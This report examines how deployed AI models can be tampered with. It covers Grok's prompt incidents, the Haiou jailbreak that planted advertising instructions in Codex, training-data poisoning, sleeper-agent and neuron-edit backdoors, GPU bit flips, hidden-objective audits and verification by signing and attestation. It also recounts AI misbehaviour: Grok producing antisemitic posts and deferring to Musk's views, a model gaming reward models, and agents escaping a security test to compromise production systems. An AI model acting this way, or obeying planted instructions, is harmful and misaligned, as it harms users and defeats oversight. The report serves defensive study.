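Czopek (2025) reports in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company updated some of the code that prepares input for the reply bot. The next day the bot praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler", sometimes without prompting from users.

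The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, called the posts dangerous, according to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025). According to the same article, Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over offensive remarks about Polish politicians, and Turkey blocked some of Grok's content.

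Late on Friday 11 July, xAI explained that the update had unexpectedly added a set of old instructions to the bot's prompt. Its engineers had removed instructions, compared the results, and blamed three of them. One encouraged Grok not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. As a result, Grok copied the extremism of earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused to respond. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system.

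The experiments make this explanation fairly credible, but Musk offered others. On 9 July he said that Grok had been too compliant with users. Three days later he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the underlying model. xAI itself said in a statement that the faulty update was independent of that model, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*.

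All these causes, and the published edit from the holiday weekend, may have contributed. But they need different fixes, since deleting old instructions does not change what a model learned in training. xAI could have helped outsiders weigh the causes by publishing the results of its experiments.

Even if the update was a mistake rather than tampering, it put unapproved instructions into use. It resembles the software rollbacks that Uptane's release counters prevent in cars, and xAI apparently had no equivalent check for retired instructions.

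### xAI's promises after May

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review every change. It also promised to add checks to ensure that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and to set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed. CNBC Africa quotes xAI as saying the team would allow it to respond faster "if all other measures fail".

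Publishing the prompts worked well at first. In July 2025 xAI found that Grok 4, its newest model, sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI changed the prompt and posted the new wording, so Willison (2025) could link to the exact lines. By November, according to the Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the repository covered Grok 4, Grok 3, the reply bot, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta then published no system prompts for their leading models.

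xAI does not seem to have kept this up through 2026. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the repository, lists the last change as six months old and the project's responsiveness as "inactive", about a year after xAI created it. xAI may have left its prompts alone for six months, but that is unlikely given how often it edited them in 2025. In April 2026 Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the system prompts of its chat products.

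xAI never described its new checks, so it is harder to tell whether its review became stricter. The July failure suggests the checks were too narrow, since the old instructions came in through a code update rather than an edit to the prompt. Reviewers therefore need to see the complete text the model will receive, after all the software has added its parts. An automatic comparison of that text with the last approved version could have caught the retired lines before any user saw them.

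The monitoring team had its first serious test in July. xAI noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but by its own account the bot kept running until the afternoon. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that the company, in its first public statement, thanked X's users for helping it identify problems quickly. These facts suggest that the team was either slow to find the problem or unable to stop the bot by itself.

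A larger failure followed in January 2026, when X users used Grok's new image feature to undress women in photographs. Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato's Grok case* (2026) cites an estimate of three million sexualised images in the 11 days before xAI restricted the feature to paying users. The requests were public, so the company almost certainly noticed them. A monitoring team is little use without the power to switch off a feature, and pausing a chatbot's public replies is much less dangerous than stopping a shuttle bus at a junction.

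xAI also did poorly in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers much more than prompts. It fell from fourth place to seventh among the companies and received a failing grade. The index's researchers looked for commitments to report serious incidents to governments and found none from xAI. The company did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have procedures that it hasn't made public.

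### Why a published prompt does not prove which prompt is running

The prompt that xAI publishes on GitHub is a copy, and the July incident showed how it can differ from the one running on the company's servers. In a blog post that month, *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about offending politically correct people appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The line may have been older than the repository or belonged to a prompt that xAI never released. Either way, a user who had read every published version would not have known about it.

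Willison noted that xAI updated the repository by hand, and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live. This would prevent honest mistakes and delays, but a company could still deliberately publish one prompt and use another. An employee who can change the live prompt might also be able to disable automatic publishing.

Published prompts can also be incomplete. xAI's files are templates, and software fills in the gaps when a user sends a message. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* reports that the public saw many of the separate instructions for Grok's personas only because Grok's website exposed them by mistake. Anthropic's published prompts apply to its own website and apps, but not to the service through which other companies use its models. Willison found that they also left out the descriptions of the tools the model can use.

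Asking the chatbot for its prompt is not a reliable check either. Willison's post began with a report that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to reveal it. He later added that this might have been a display fault, and that a prompt another user had obtained might have come from a web search. He concluded that outsiders could not tell.

Outsiders can instead test the chatbot's behaviour, but small changes are hard to find this way. Suppose that a hidden instruction alters one answer in 500. A tester who asks 100 questions has only an 18% chance of seeing an altered answer:

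1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18.

The tester would need about 1,500 questions for a 95% chance of seeing the altered answer, and would also have to recognise it as wrong. The May edit was easy to notice because it brought South Africa into conversations about baseball. If it had slightly slanted Grok's answers to questions about South Africa, users might have mistaken the slant for the model's usual opinion. The known incidents are probably not a fair sample, because the clumsiest edits are the most likely to be discovered.

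A company could make its record harder to falsify by signing and dating each prompt in a public log that nobody can rewrite. Proving that the logged prompt is the one in use would require further evidence, such as a report from the server's hardware. Publication is still worthwhile without that proof, because a company that secretly uses a different prompt has made a false public statement, which employees who know about it can expose and a court can punish.

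### Who may change a model's objectives

The employee who edited Grok's standing instructions in February did so without approval. If a manager had approved the same edit, it would not have been tampering, but users would have received the same one-sided answers. Users also have to rely on xAI's own account of which edits it approved.

The holiday-weekend edit was public and had the company's approval. According to a legal claim, the same was true of instructions that led to some of the harm in January 2026. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI over sexualised images that Grok made of her. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports her lawyers' argument that the system prompt imposed no restrictions on adult sexual content and told Grok to assume that users had good intentions. According to GDN Online, the prompt also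 told Grok not to help people who were clearly trying to commit crimes. One of her lawyers, Ravi Naik, said that Grok had behaved as its designers chose.

These are allegations, and the image model's training and filters may have mattered more than the prompt. But if the lawyers are right, the prompt would have passed every check for unauthorised changes. An owner's edit may do more harm than a rogue employee's, because nobody inside the company is trying to reverse it. Volkswagen's emissions software, for example, was approved by the company and stayed in its cars for years.

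AInauten's *Labour MP suing Elon Musk’s xAI* notes that the lawyers relied on instructions xAI had posted publicly. Publication gave an injured person evidence against the company, which is one of the best arguments for publishing. But if only some companies publish their prompts, they may face more lawsuits than companies that keep theirs secret, so a voluntary practice may not last.

Few rules yet cover such changes. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to supplying a specification of how they intend a model to behave. The specification must include the system prompt, the topics on which the model should refuse instructions, and how it should rank conflicting instructions. California and New York laws require developers to report critical safety incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, these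 include unauthorised changes to a model's weights that cause death or injury, but an edit to a system prompt like those of February and May 2025 would not qualify.

It makes sense to leave an owner in charge of day-to-day changes, because the owner is legally responsible for the product and has to be able to correct it quickly, as xAI did when Grok 4 was looking up Musk's views. That problem also shows that an owner can influence a model without editing anything. By xAI's account, Grok 4 reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but that xAI had made it, so it searched for what the company or Musk had said. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that this happened especially on controversial subjects.

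A company can limit its owner's authority without slowing urgent repairs. It could let one person tighten the model's restrictions at once, but require a second approval and a delay before anyone, including the chief executive, loosens them. Musk's remark about working on the prompt himself does not show whether anyone reviewed his changes. A reviewer is a weak check on an owner who can dismiss them, so public notice of the change would matter more than the second approval.

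Public notice is most useful when the company also states what it intends. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. Outsiders can use such a document to object to an instruction even if the company approved it. For example, an order to hide criticism of the owner would conflict with a public commitment to honesty, whoever wrote the order.

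A mismatch between the statement and the model's behaviour does not reveal the cause, which could be tampering, a training failure or a secret decision by management. Broad values are also harder to test than specific rules. OpenAI retired much of its detailed style guidance in the October revision because it wants more capable models to use judgement. The change may well improve the models, but it leaves outsiders with fewer exact statements to check.

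### Haiou and the instructions of coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, often read their standing instructions from files on the user's computer. Other software on that computer may be able to change those files. In November 2026, the security company Check Point described such a case in *Prompt Adware*. A free package called Haiou altered the instructions of OpenAI's coding agent Codex so that Codex inserted advertisements into its replies.

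People installed Haiou to jailbreak Codex, or make it ignore its safety limits. Haiou also added an instruction to the file that applies to all of the agent's work, so that some ordinary messages produced an advertisement for a paid service that relays requests to AI models. Check Point thinks Haiou's developer gave the jailbreak away to attract customers for this service, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Prompt Adware Hidden in OpenAI Codex Jailbreak Toolkit* (2026). Such a service might find buyers in mainland China, where Codex is not officially available.

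Nobody has published how many people were affected. Haiou appeared on GitHub on 10 July 2026, and by early November users had copied it 77 times and bookmarked it 403 times. It was also bundled with Codex-X, a tool for changing Codex's settings, so some people may have received it without looking for a jailbreak.

Check Point found little harm. Drimel (2026), in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk*, writes that the company did not see Haiou steal any data and has no evidence that the advertised service is malicious. He is more concerned that the same method could bias an agent's technical advice or recommendations without the user noticing. A programmer would notice an advertisement but might never suspect an agent that keeps suggesting one supplier's code library.

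Haiou complicates the question of who had authority over the agent's instructions, because three parties had a claim to it. OpenAI had set limits that the user chose to remove. The user controlled the computer and agreed to the jailbreak, but presumably not to the advertising. The package's author had no right to change the instructions beyond what the user had accepted. The advertising was therefore tampering from the user's point of view, whereas OpenAI would consider the whole package tampering.

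Ordinary security software may overlook this kind of change because it mainly looks for harmful programs, and Haiou's instruction is plain text. However, the text is easy to read for anyone who knows where to look. *A Free Codex Jailbreak Rewrites the Agent's Instructions* (Duggan, 2026) advises anyone whose team installed Haiou or Codex-X to inspect the agent's global instructions. Deleting the package may leave the added text in place.

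A company can automate this checking by keeping an approved copy of each instruction file, comparing hashes whenever an agent starts, and restoring the approved copy if they differ. It should also store the files where neither the agent nor a newly installed package can write to them. Add-ons that contain instructions need the same review as program code. As Drimel told The Hacker News, prompts and third-party components have become "part of the trust chain".

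The model itself may provide some protection. Haiou's developer had apparently also experimented with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. When Check Point tested this, Claude Code recognised the inserted instruction as an attack and did not follow it. But one refusal is limited evidence, and a less obviously malicious instruction might look like a legitimate preference. An agent also has to obey most of its instruction file, or its owner could not use the file to correct it.

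## Experiments with hidden changes to model weights and training data

Anyone who opened the right file could read the text that Haiou had added to Codex's instructions. Changes to a model's weights are much harder to interpret, because what the model refuses or recommends depends on billions of numbers together, and none of them can be read as a rule, the way a line of code can.

Testers have to judge a model mostly by its behaviour. This works poorly against a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present. Suppose the signal is a random string of eight letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible strings, so a tester who tried a million of them would have about a 0.0005% chance of finding the right one. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which had to detect an emissions test in order to cut emissions during it, a backdoored model doesn't have to detect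 tests, because it behaves well whenever the signal is absent.

Researchers call models with hidden backdoors "sleeper agents". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites earlier work at Anthropic, where researchers deliberately built one and found in 2024 that standard safety training could leave the hidden behaviour in place.

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage is fairly easy to detect because it lowers the model's scores. Most of the experiments below concern subversion, which can leave the scores almost unchanged.

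### Poisoned training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much text an attacker would have to plant in a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, they trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights). They assumed the attacker could add documents to the training data but had no access to the developer's computers. In the main experiments, 250 malicious documents were enough at every size to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish when a particular signal appeared.

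Earlier work had often assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data. Larger models would then be safer, because they train on more text. The largest model in the experiment trained on about 20 times as much text as the smallest, so under this assumption the attacker would have needed about 5,000 documents instead of 250.

A developer is unlikely to find a few hundred malicious documents by reading samples. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). If a typical document has 1,000 tokens, that is 260 million documents, of which about one in a million is malicious. An inspector who read 10,000 documents at random would have a 1% chance of seeing one. The developer needs automatic filters that check every document, and records of where the data came from.

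The experiment does not show that 250 documents would compromise a leading commercial model. A model with 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than secretly writing insecure code. Commercial developers also filter their data and train their models further, which might remove or weaken a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne say the result suggests that a few documents could poison a model of any size, but this goes well beyond the sizes tested. They also cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data, so it is risky to count on size as a defence.

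Developers and their customers also train finished models further to teach them particular skills, such as programming. This post-training uses much less data, which often comes from outside the company. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft report of 12 November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) describe how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's code. A company can therefore compromise a sound model while adapting it to its own work.

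Attackers can also tamper with training data through agents, because many agents learn from recordings of other agents using real websites and software. If a web page contains hidden instructions and the recorded agent obeys them, the recording can become a bad example in the next model's training data. Developers should screen these recordings as carefully as they screen text from untrusted sources.

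These poisoning results show what can happen to the models and data that researchers tested. They do not measure how often poisoned material gets past the filters of companies such as OpenAI and Google, which keep most details of their filtering secret.

### Changes to finished weights

An attacker who can alter the finished weights does not need to poison any training data. In *Lazare, veni foras*, a November 2026 Microsoft paper, Zeng, Severi and colleagues planted backdoors by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons. A single layer of the smallest model they tested has more than 12,000 of these small units of calculation. When a trigger signal appeared, the altered model issued a command the researchers had chosen. An agent using the model would then run that command with whatever permissions the agent had.

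The researchers tested Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, three models whose weights anyone can download. The altered Nemotron model issued the command in at least 98.8% of the test sessions that contained the signal, and in none of the sessions they checked without it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports success rates from 51% to 99.5% for the other two, depending on the set-up.

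Ordinary tests gave little sign of the change. The altered Qwen models kept most of their original performance on a mathematics test. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on practical tasks, the pass rate fell from 46.59% to 42.05%. A company that knew the original score might investigate the drop, but a company that had only the altered model would have no earlier score to compare.

The backdoor occasionally activated without its signal, which could reveal its presence. In one set-up, the Nemotron model issued the command in 0.14% of sessions without the signal, or about one in 700. At that rate, a company running 10,000 sessions a day would find about 14 unexplained commands daily if it kept and reviewed logs.

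The attacker must be able to change the weights before the company deploys the model. An employee could do this, or an outsider with a stolen account or access to the systems that build and store the model. This is much easier with openly available models, because anyone can publish an altered version. Zeng and colleagues note that people often download compressed or adapted versions made by third parties, so a version that differs from the original would not seem suspicious.

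Attackers may not need much specialist knowledge either. In February 2026, Claude Code, running on Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, discovered the central idea on its own, and attackers have access to similar agents.

The researchers used a short, harmless command, and their success rates measure how often the model issued it, not how often a complete attack would work. One altered model produced exactly the intended action only 40% of the time in an agent format it had not encountered during the edit. The researchers did not test the largest commercial models, whose weights outsiders cannot normally access. For those models, the research mainly strengthens the case for controlling what employees can change.

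A company can also limit the damage from a backdoor without finding it. Microsoft recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting their network connections, and having a person approve risky actions (Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). These measures are separate from the agent and work for actions that software can recognise and block, but they would not stop an agent from giving slightly biased advice.

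### Faults in AI hardware

The copy of a model's weights in a computer's memory may be wrong even if the stored weights are correct. In October 2026, CNN reported research showing that attackers could hack the hardware behind major AI models to make chatbots give faulty and dangerous answers (Lyngaas, 2026, *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*). The best-known earlier demonstration only made models less accurate.

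That demonstration, GPUHammer, came from Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto in 2025. It affected graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most large AI models. Memory stores each weight as bits (ones and zeros), and electrical interference from neighbouring memory can flip a bit. One wrong bit can make a weight thousands of times larger. According to iTnews' *Researchers demo AI-crippling GPUHammer attack*, one flipped bit reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to less than 0.5%.

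Banerjee and Aarne would call this sabotage, and an operator would soon notice that nearly every answer was wrong. Making a chatbot give dangerous answers while it otherwise seems normal would be subversion, and would be harder to detect.

The attacker in the Toronto work had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim. The University of Toronto's *U of T researchers find GPU vulnerability with catastrophic effects* says the main risk is therefore in cloud computing, where several customers may share a chip, rather than on home or office computers. A developer that reserves whole machines for its own models is less exposed to this attack.

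The chipmaker NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting memory, which can repair a flipped bit. This slows machine-learning tasks by up to 10%, according to the University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*, and attacks that flip more bits at once might overwhelm the error correction. A cloud company with thousands of GPUs would lose a lot of computing power, so it may be tempted to leave the protection off.

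Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) describes later research in which bit flips on a GPU let an attacker go beyond corrupting a model and take control of the whole machine. The attack works only if a hardware feature that restricts which memory a device can reach is off, as it is by default. An attacker with that much control could alter the weights, the system prompt and the filters, as well as any software on the machine that checks them. The seL4 proofs would not hold on such a machine.

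Flipped bits in memory do not change the stored file, so a hash of that file would still match. But reloading the weights from storage removes the damage, unless the attacker has also taken over the machine. Regular reloading is therefore an easy way to limit how long such a change lasts.

Neither the GPUHammer result nor the later attacks show that anyone has altered a commercial chatbot this way. Large providers often spread one model over many chips and control who else can use those chips. An attacker would have to find the right machine as well as cause the right fault.

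### An audit for a planted objective

If a model's objective is suspect, investigators can look for evidence in its behaviour, weights and training data. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) reports an experiment, led by Anthropic, that tested how well this works. The researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The teams did not know the objective or how the researchers had trained it into the model.

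The objective involved reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. Real reward models have flaws, and a language model can learn to exploit them for higher scores. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing many such flaws, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited flaws that this second stage had not covered, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of getting high scores from reward models, not just the specific behaviors it was trained to perform.

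Three of the four teams found the objective. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. The successful teams questioned the model in unusual ways, searched the training documents, and used a method that splits the model's internal activity into parts that people can sometimes recognise as concepts.

The comparison between the teams suggests that access matters a great deal, but only the fourth team had restricted access, so skill or luck may also explain the difference. Most customers of commercial chatbots and any regulator that can test a model only through its public service are in the fourth team's position. An authority that wants to check for planted objectives should therefore ask for access to the weights and training data.

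The experiment was in some ways easier than a real investigation. The training data contained documents describing the flaws the model exploited, evidence that a careful attacker would try not to leave. The hidden objective also affected many ordinary answers, so the teams could notice odd behaviour without first finding a secret trigger. All four teams might have missed a backdoor that responded to only one phrase.

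The teams also investigated only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so the experiment cannot show how often skilled investigators would report one in a model that had none. Such a false alarm could lead a developer to withdraw a sound model or suspect an innocent employee. A better test would give each team several models, some without hidden objectives, and count both missed objectives and false alarms.

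### Scanning for backdoors

A full audit takes skilled people a lot of time, so researchers have also tried to automate the search. Ordinary malware scanners can miss a backdoor in the weights because it is not a program, and they can miss an instruction like Haiou's for the same reason.

In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner that looks for signs of poisoning in a model. According to AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors*, poisoned models tend to memorise their training data and show unusual internal patterns. The scanner uses both tendencies, and its user does not need to know what signal triggers the backdoor or what the backdoor does. But the user must be able to inspect the model's internal workings, so the scanner suits a company that downloads a model better than one that rents access to it. It may also miss a backdoor planted without poisoning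 any training data, like the one in the November paper.

The November paper gives error rates for a different detector, which an AI agent built. Without an original copy to compare with, the detector caught 91.4% of the altered checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9.7% of the others. These rates are encouraging for a first attempt, but a false-alarm rate near 10% causes trouble when few models are bad. Suppose a website hosts 10,000 models and someone has altered ten of them. The detector would flag about nine of the altered models, along with

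9,990 × 0.097 ≈ 969 clean ones.

Fewer than one in 100 of the detector's alarms would be correct. The website could still use the detector to choose which models to examine more closely, but it should not remove a model because of an alarm alone.

Comparing the model's weights with the originals is more reliable. If nobody should have changed the model, a different hash is enough to reveal tampering. If a company has legitimately adapted the model, all the hashes will differ even without tampering, so investigators have to look at the pattern of the changes. Zeng and colleagues found that ordinary adaptation changes many weights slightly, whereas their backdoor changed a few by a lot. The comparison works only if the company knows which original the model came from and can get a trustworthy copy of it. An attacker who knew about the comparison might try to spread the changes over more weights.

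Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) likewise reports that the most capable AI agents can spot the unusual edits. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, warned that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". How much a clean result lowers the chance of a backdoor depends on how well the scanner detects that kind of backdoor, and nobody has measured this for kinds they have not thought of.

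### Disarming a backdoor

A defender could also try to remove a backdoor without finding its signal. *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"; Antipov, 2026) describes three such methods.

One method cleans the small sets of extra weights that companies often train to adapt a ready-made model. It cut the success rate of attacks from nearly 100% to less than 10%, and the model kept its original abilities and what it had learned from the adaptation. A second method steers malicious behaviour during training into a separate part of the model, which the developer switches off before use. In most tests, across four model families and three kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 100% to between 0 and 10%.

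The third method is for developers who have no clean copy of the model and don't know what the attacker hid. They plant several backdoors in copies of the suspect model and note which internal parts these backdoors share. They then suppress those parts in the suspect model and retrain it briefly on ordinary tasks to restore its quality. The method assumes that the attacker's backdoor relies on the same parts, which may not be true of a new kind of backdoor.

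A remaining success rate of 10% can still be dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

The attempts may not be independent, since a cleaned model that ignores the signal once may always ignore it. But a company should still limit what the agent can do if one harmful command is enough to cause damage.

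A more basic problem with all three results is that the researchers knew the signal, because they had planted the backdoors. They could give the signal after the cleaning and see whether the model still responded. A company that does not know the signal cannot run this test. It can clean a model and check that it still does its ordinary work, but it won't know whether there was a backdoor or whether any of it remains. If a trustworthy earlier version exists, restoring it is safer than trying to repair the suspect one.

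### Cases outside the laboratory

One could reasonably regard these backdoors as a laboratory concern. Researchers planted them, usually with access that a real attacker would struggle to get. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use the method described in its November paper. Criminals also have easier options, such as stealing a password or hiding instructions in an email. Someone who can alter a company's model may already be able to do worse things to its computers.

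In the best-known reported case, from 2025, Banerjee and Aarne say that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek then trained its model R1 on it. Users could afterwards get around the model's safety limits. If this is right, one person with no access to DeepSeek weakened a widely used model's limits just by publishing text. But Banerjee and Aarne's source is an account that Pliny co-wrote, and DeepSeek has not released its training data, so outsiders cannot easily check whether the text caused the weakness. Users can also get around many models' limits without any poisoning.

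The websites from which people download AI models are also vulnerable. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that, in July 2026, its agents escaped from a security test and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, one such website. OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards for the test. Nothing in this account indicates that the agents altered any models. But an intruder with the right access to such a site could replace a popular model with a backdoored one and reach its users, as the SolarWinds hackers reached that company's customers.

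There may also be few known cases because few people have noticed the tampering. Banerjee argues that the most successful sabotage operations never become public, because victims are reluctant to admit them and attackers have no reason to advertise. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of known cases as proof of safety, particularly since the experiments show that ordinary tests miss backdoors. But the same argument could support almost any fear, so it cannot show that hidden tampering is common.

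The risk depends largely on where a model comes from. If a company downloads an altered model from a stranger and lets it run commands on its computers, an attacker can easily get the access that the November paper assumes, and the danger is already practical. No successful backdoor in the leading commercial models is publicly known, and the most likely routes to one are a dishonest employee or poisoned training data. Cars were in a similar position when the Impala research was done, years before the CAN bus thefts.

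## Proposals for verifying that a deployed model is the approved one

Dishonest employees and poisoned training data are problems inside a developer's systems, which customers cannot inspect. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne describe how developers could protect those systems and how the US government could help. Some of their measures already exist as standards or in-house tools, while others need research.

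### How *AI Integrity* ranks the threats

Banerjee and Aarne divide subversion, which makes a model serve an attacker, into three kinds. They worry least about a general political slant, because testers can find it by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find. The worst kind in the long run would be a "secret loyalty", where the model serves someone's interests in many situations without needing a signal to start.

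They thought that current models could not yet scheme for an attacker in this way. But according to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into openly available models, and audits that only question the model do not detect them.

Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers because they have the money, staff and strategic motive. They rate both insiders and terrorists as moderately likely to attack, but terrorists as less likely to succeed. They leave out ordinary criminals, who can earn more from ransomware or stealing the weights.

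The fourth group on their list is AI systems with goals of their own, which they expected to become capable of such attacks soon. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low" for the risk that its models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company cited recent security incidents, including cyberattacks that three of its models carried out during internal tests.

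Banerjee and Aarne give poisoned training data the highest priority among methods of attack. They give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because deleting weights or adding random noise leaves obvious traces. But subtler changes are possible. The backdoor that Microsoft's researchers made by editing a few neurons left ordinary test scores almost unchanged, so direct changes probably deserve a higher priority. Banerjee and Aarne are more concerned about a "model swap" than about direct changes. In a model swap, an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the approved one with it.

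### Checking the files and the servers

A hash check detects both an edited model and a swapped one, unless the attacker has also replaced the reference hash. Banerjee and Aarne recommend repeating the check while the model is in service, ideally through hardware whose results the server's own software cannot falsify. Each check takes little computing time. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A computer that hashes two gigabytes a second would need about 17 minutes, and 100 such computers sharing the work would need ten seconds.

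A model also comes with other files, such as its configuration and the tokenizer, which converts text into numbers. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine files from different versions, as in the mismatched updates that Uptane guards against. The Model Signing format, published in June 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, prevents this by listing every file's hash and using a single signature for the whole list. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, announced the accompanying software in April 2025.

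*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) calls the format ready for adoption, but Sigstore's *model-signing* (2025) still labelled the software "alpha" that October. The designers planned to add details of the training data.

Signing mainly helps people who download models. A customer who rents a model over the internet never receives the files, so has nothing to check. Attestation could fill this gap by having the server's hardware sign a report of what it has loaded. Some server and AI processors can already produce such reports. For an AI service, the report would have to cover the program that loads the model, the hash of the weights, and the system prompt. Banerjee and Aarne want future security standards to include this, so that users can confirm which model and prompt they are using. Attestation would have shown whether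 Grok was running the prompts xAI published.

In a 2026 draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif writes that no production system signs each answer to tie it to a particular model version and its training data. Sharif proposes a chain of signed records running from the data to the answer, but this is one person's draft and not a standard.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) reported in October that a prototype running on its production service checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company started the project because very sophisticated attackers might one day modify its models after training. While building the prototype, it began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems, which has already caught one extremely rare, harmless fault. The roadmap does not explain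 how the prototype works or offer customers a way to run the check themselves.

### Approvals, logs and records of data

Hashes show that a model matches the approved one, but people still have to decide which model to approve. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that at least two people authorise each release and that someone independent confirm that the approved model was deployed. They also recommend that the developer record who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it is meant to behave.

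An insider might later alter that record. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable because each entry includes a hash of the previous entry. If someone changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches the hash stored in the next entry, and correcting the stored hash creates a mismatch with the entry after that. The log's owner could still rewrite everything from that point on, so outsiders need to keep copies of recent hashes.

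Sigstore, a signing service that works with the OpenSSF format, keeps a log of this kind. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the person or program signing a model receives a certificate valid only long enough to sign it. The certificate and signature then go into the log, where the company can spot a model that a rogue employee has signed in its name. But someone at the company has to watch the log, because an entry does not stop anyone from using the model.

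For training data, Banerjee and Aarne want developers to record where each item came from, when they collected it, and every change they made to it. Developers should also keep the data in storage that nobody can overwrite, and require more than one person to approve changes to a dataset. If a model wrote the data, the record should identify the model. Researchers have found that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it, if the model trained on that text has the same origins. A person reading the text would see nothing wrong, so the record may be the only sign that a trait could have been passed on.

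Filters that remove poisoned text help less than their accuracy suggests. Banerjee and Aarne consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. To get 250 past it, an attacker would have to plant 250,000, or roughly 290 million tokens. That is 1,000 times as many as without the filter, but only about 0.0003% of the 100 trillion tokens that might go into a very large model. The calculation assumes that 250 documents would be enough to poison a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiments.

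Some poisoned data may pass any current filter. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, whose poisoned examples a language model could not filter out even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. An attacker may also tamper with the filter. The developer can check for this by planting known bad examples, or "canaries", and seeing whether the filter catches them.

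### Why training is harder to check

A finished model has one correct hash, but a model in training changes at every step, so there is no approved version to compare it with. An auditor could instead repeat the training from the same data and check whether this produces the same weights.

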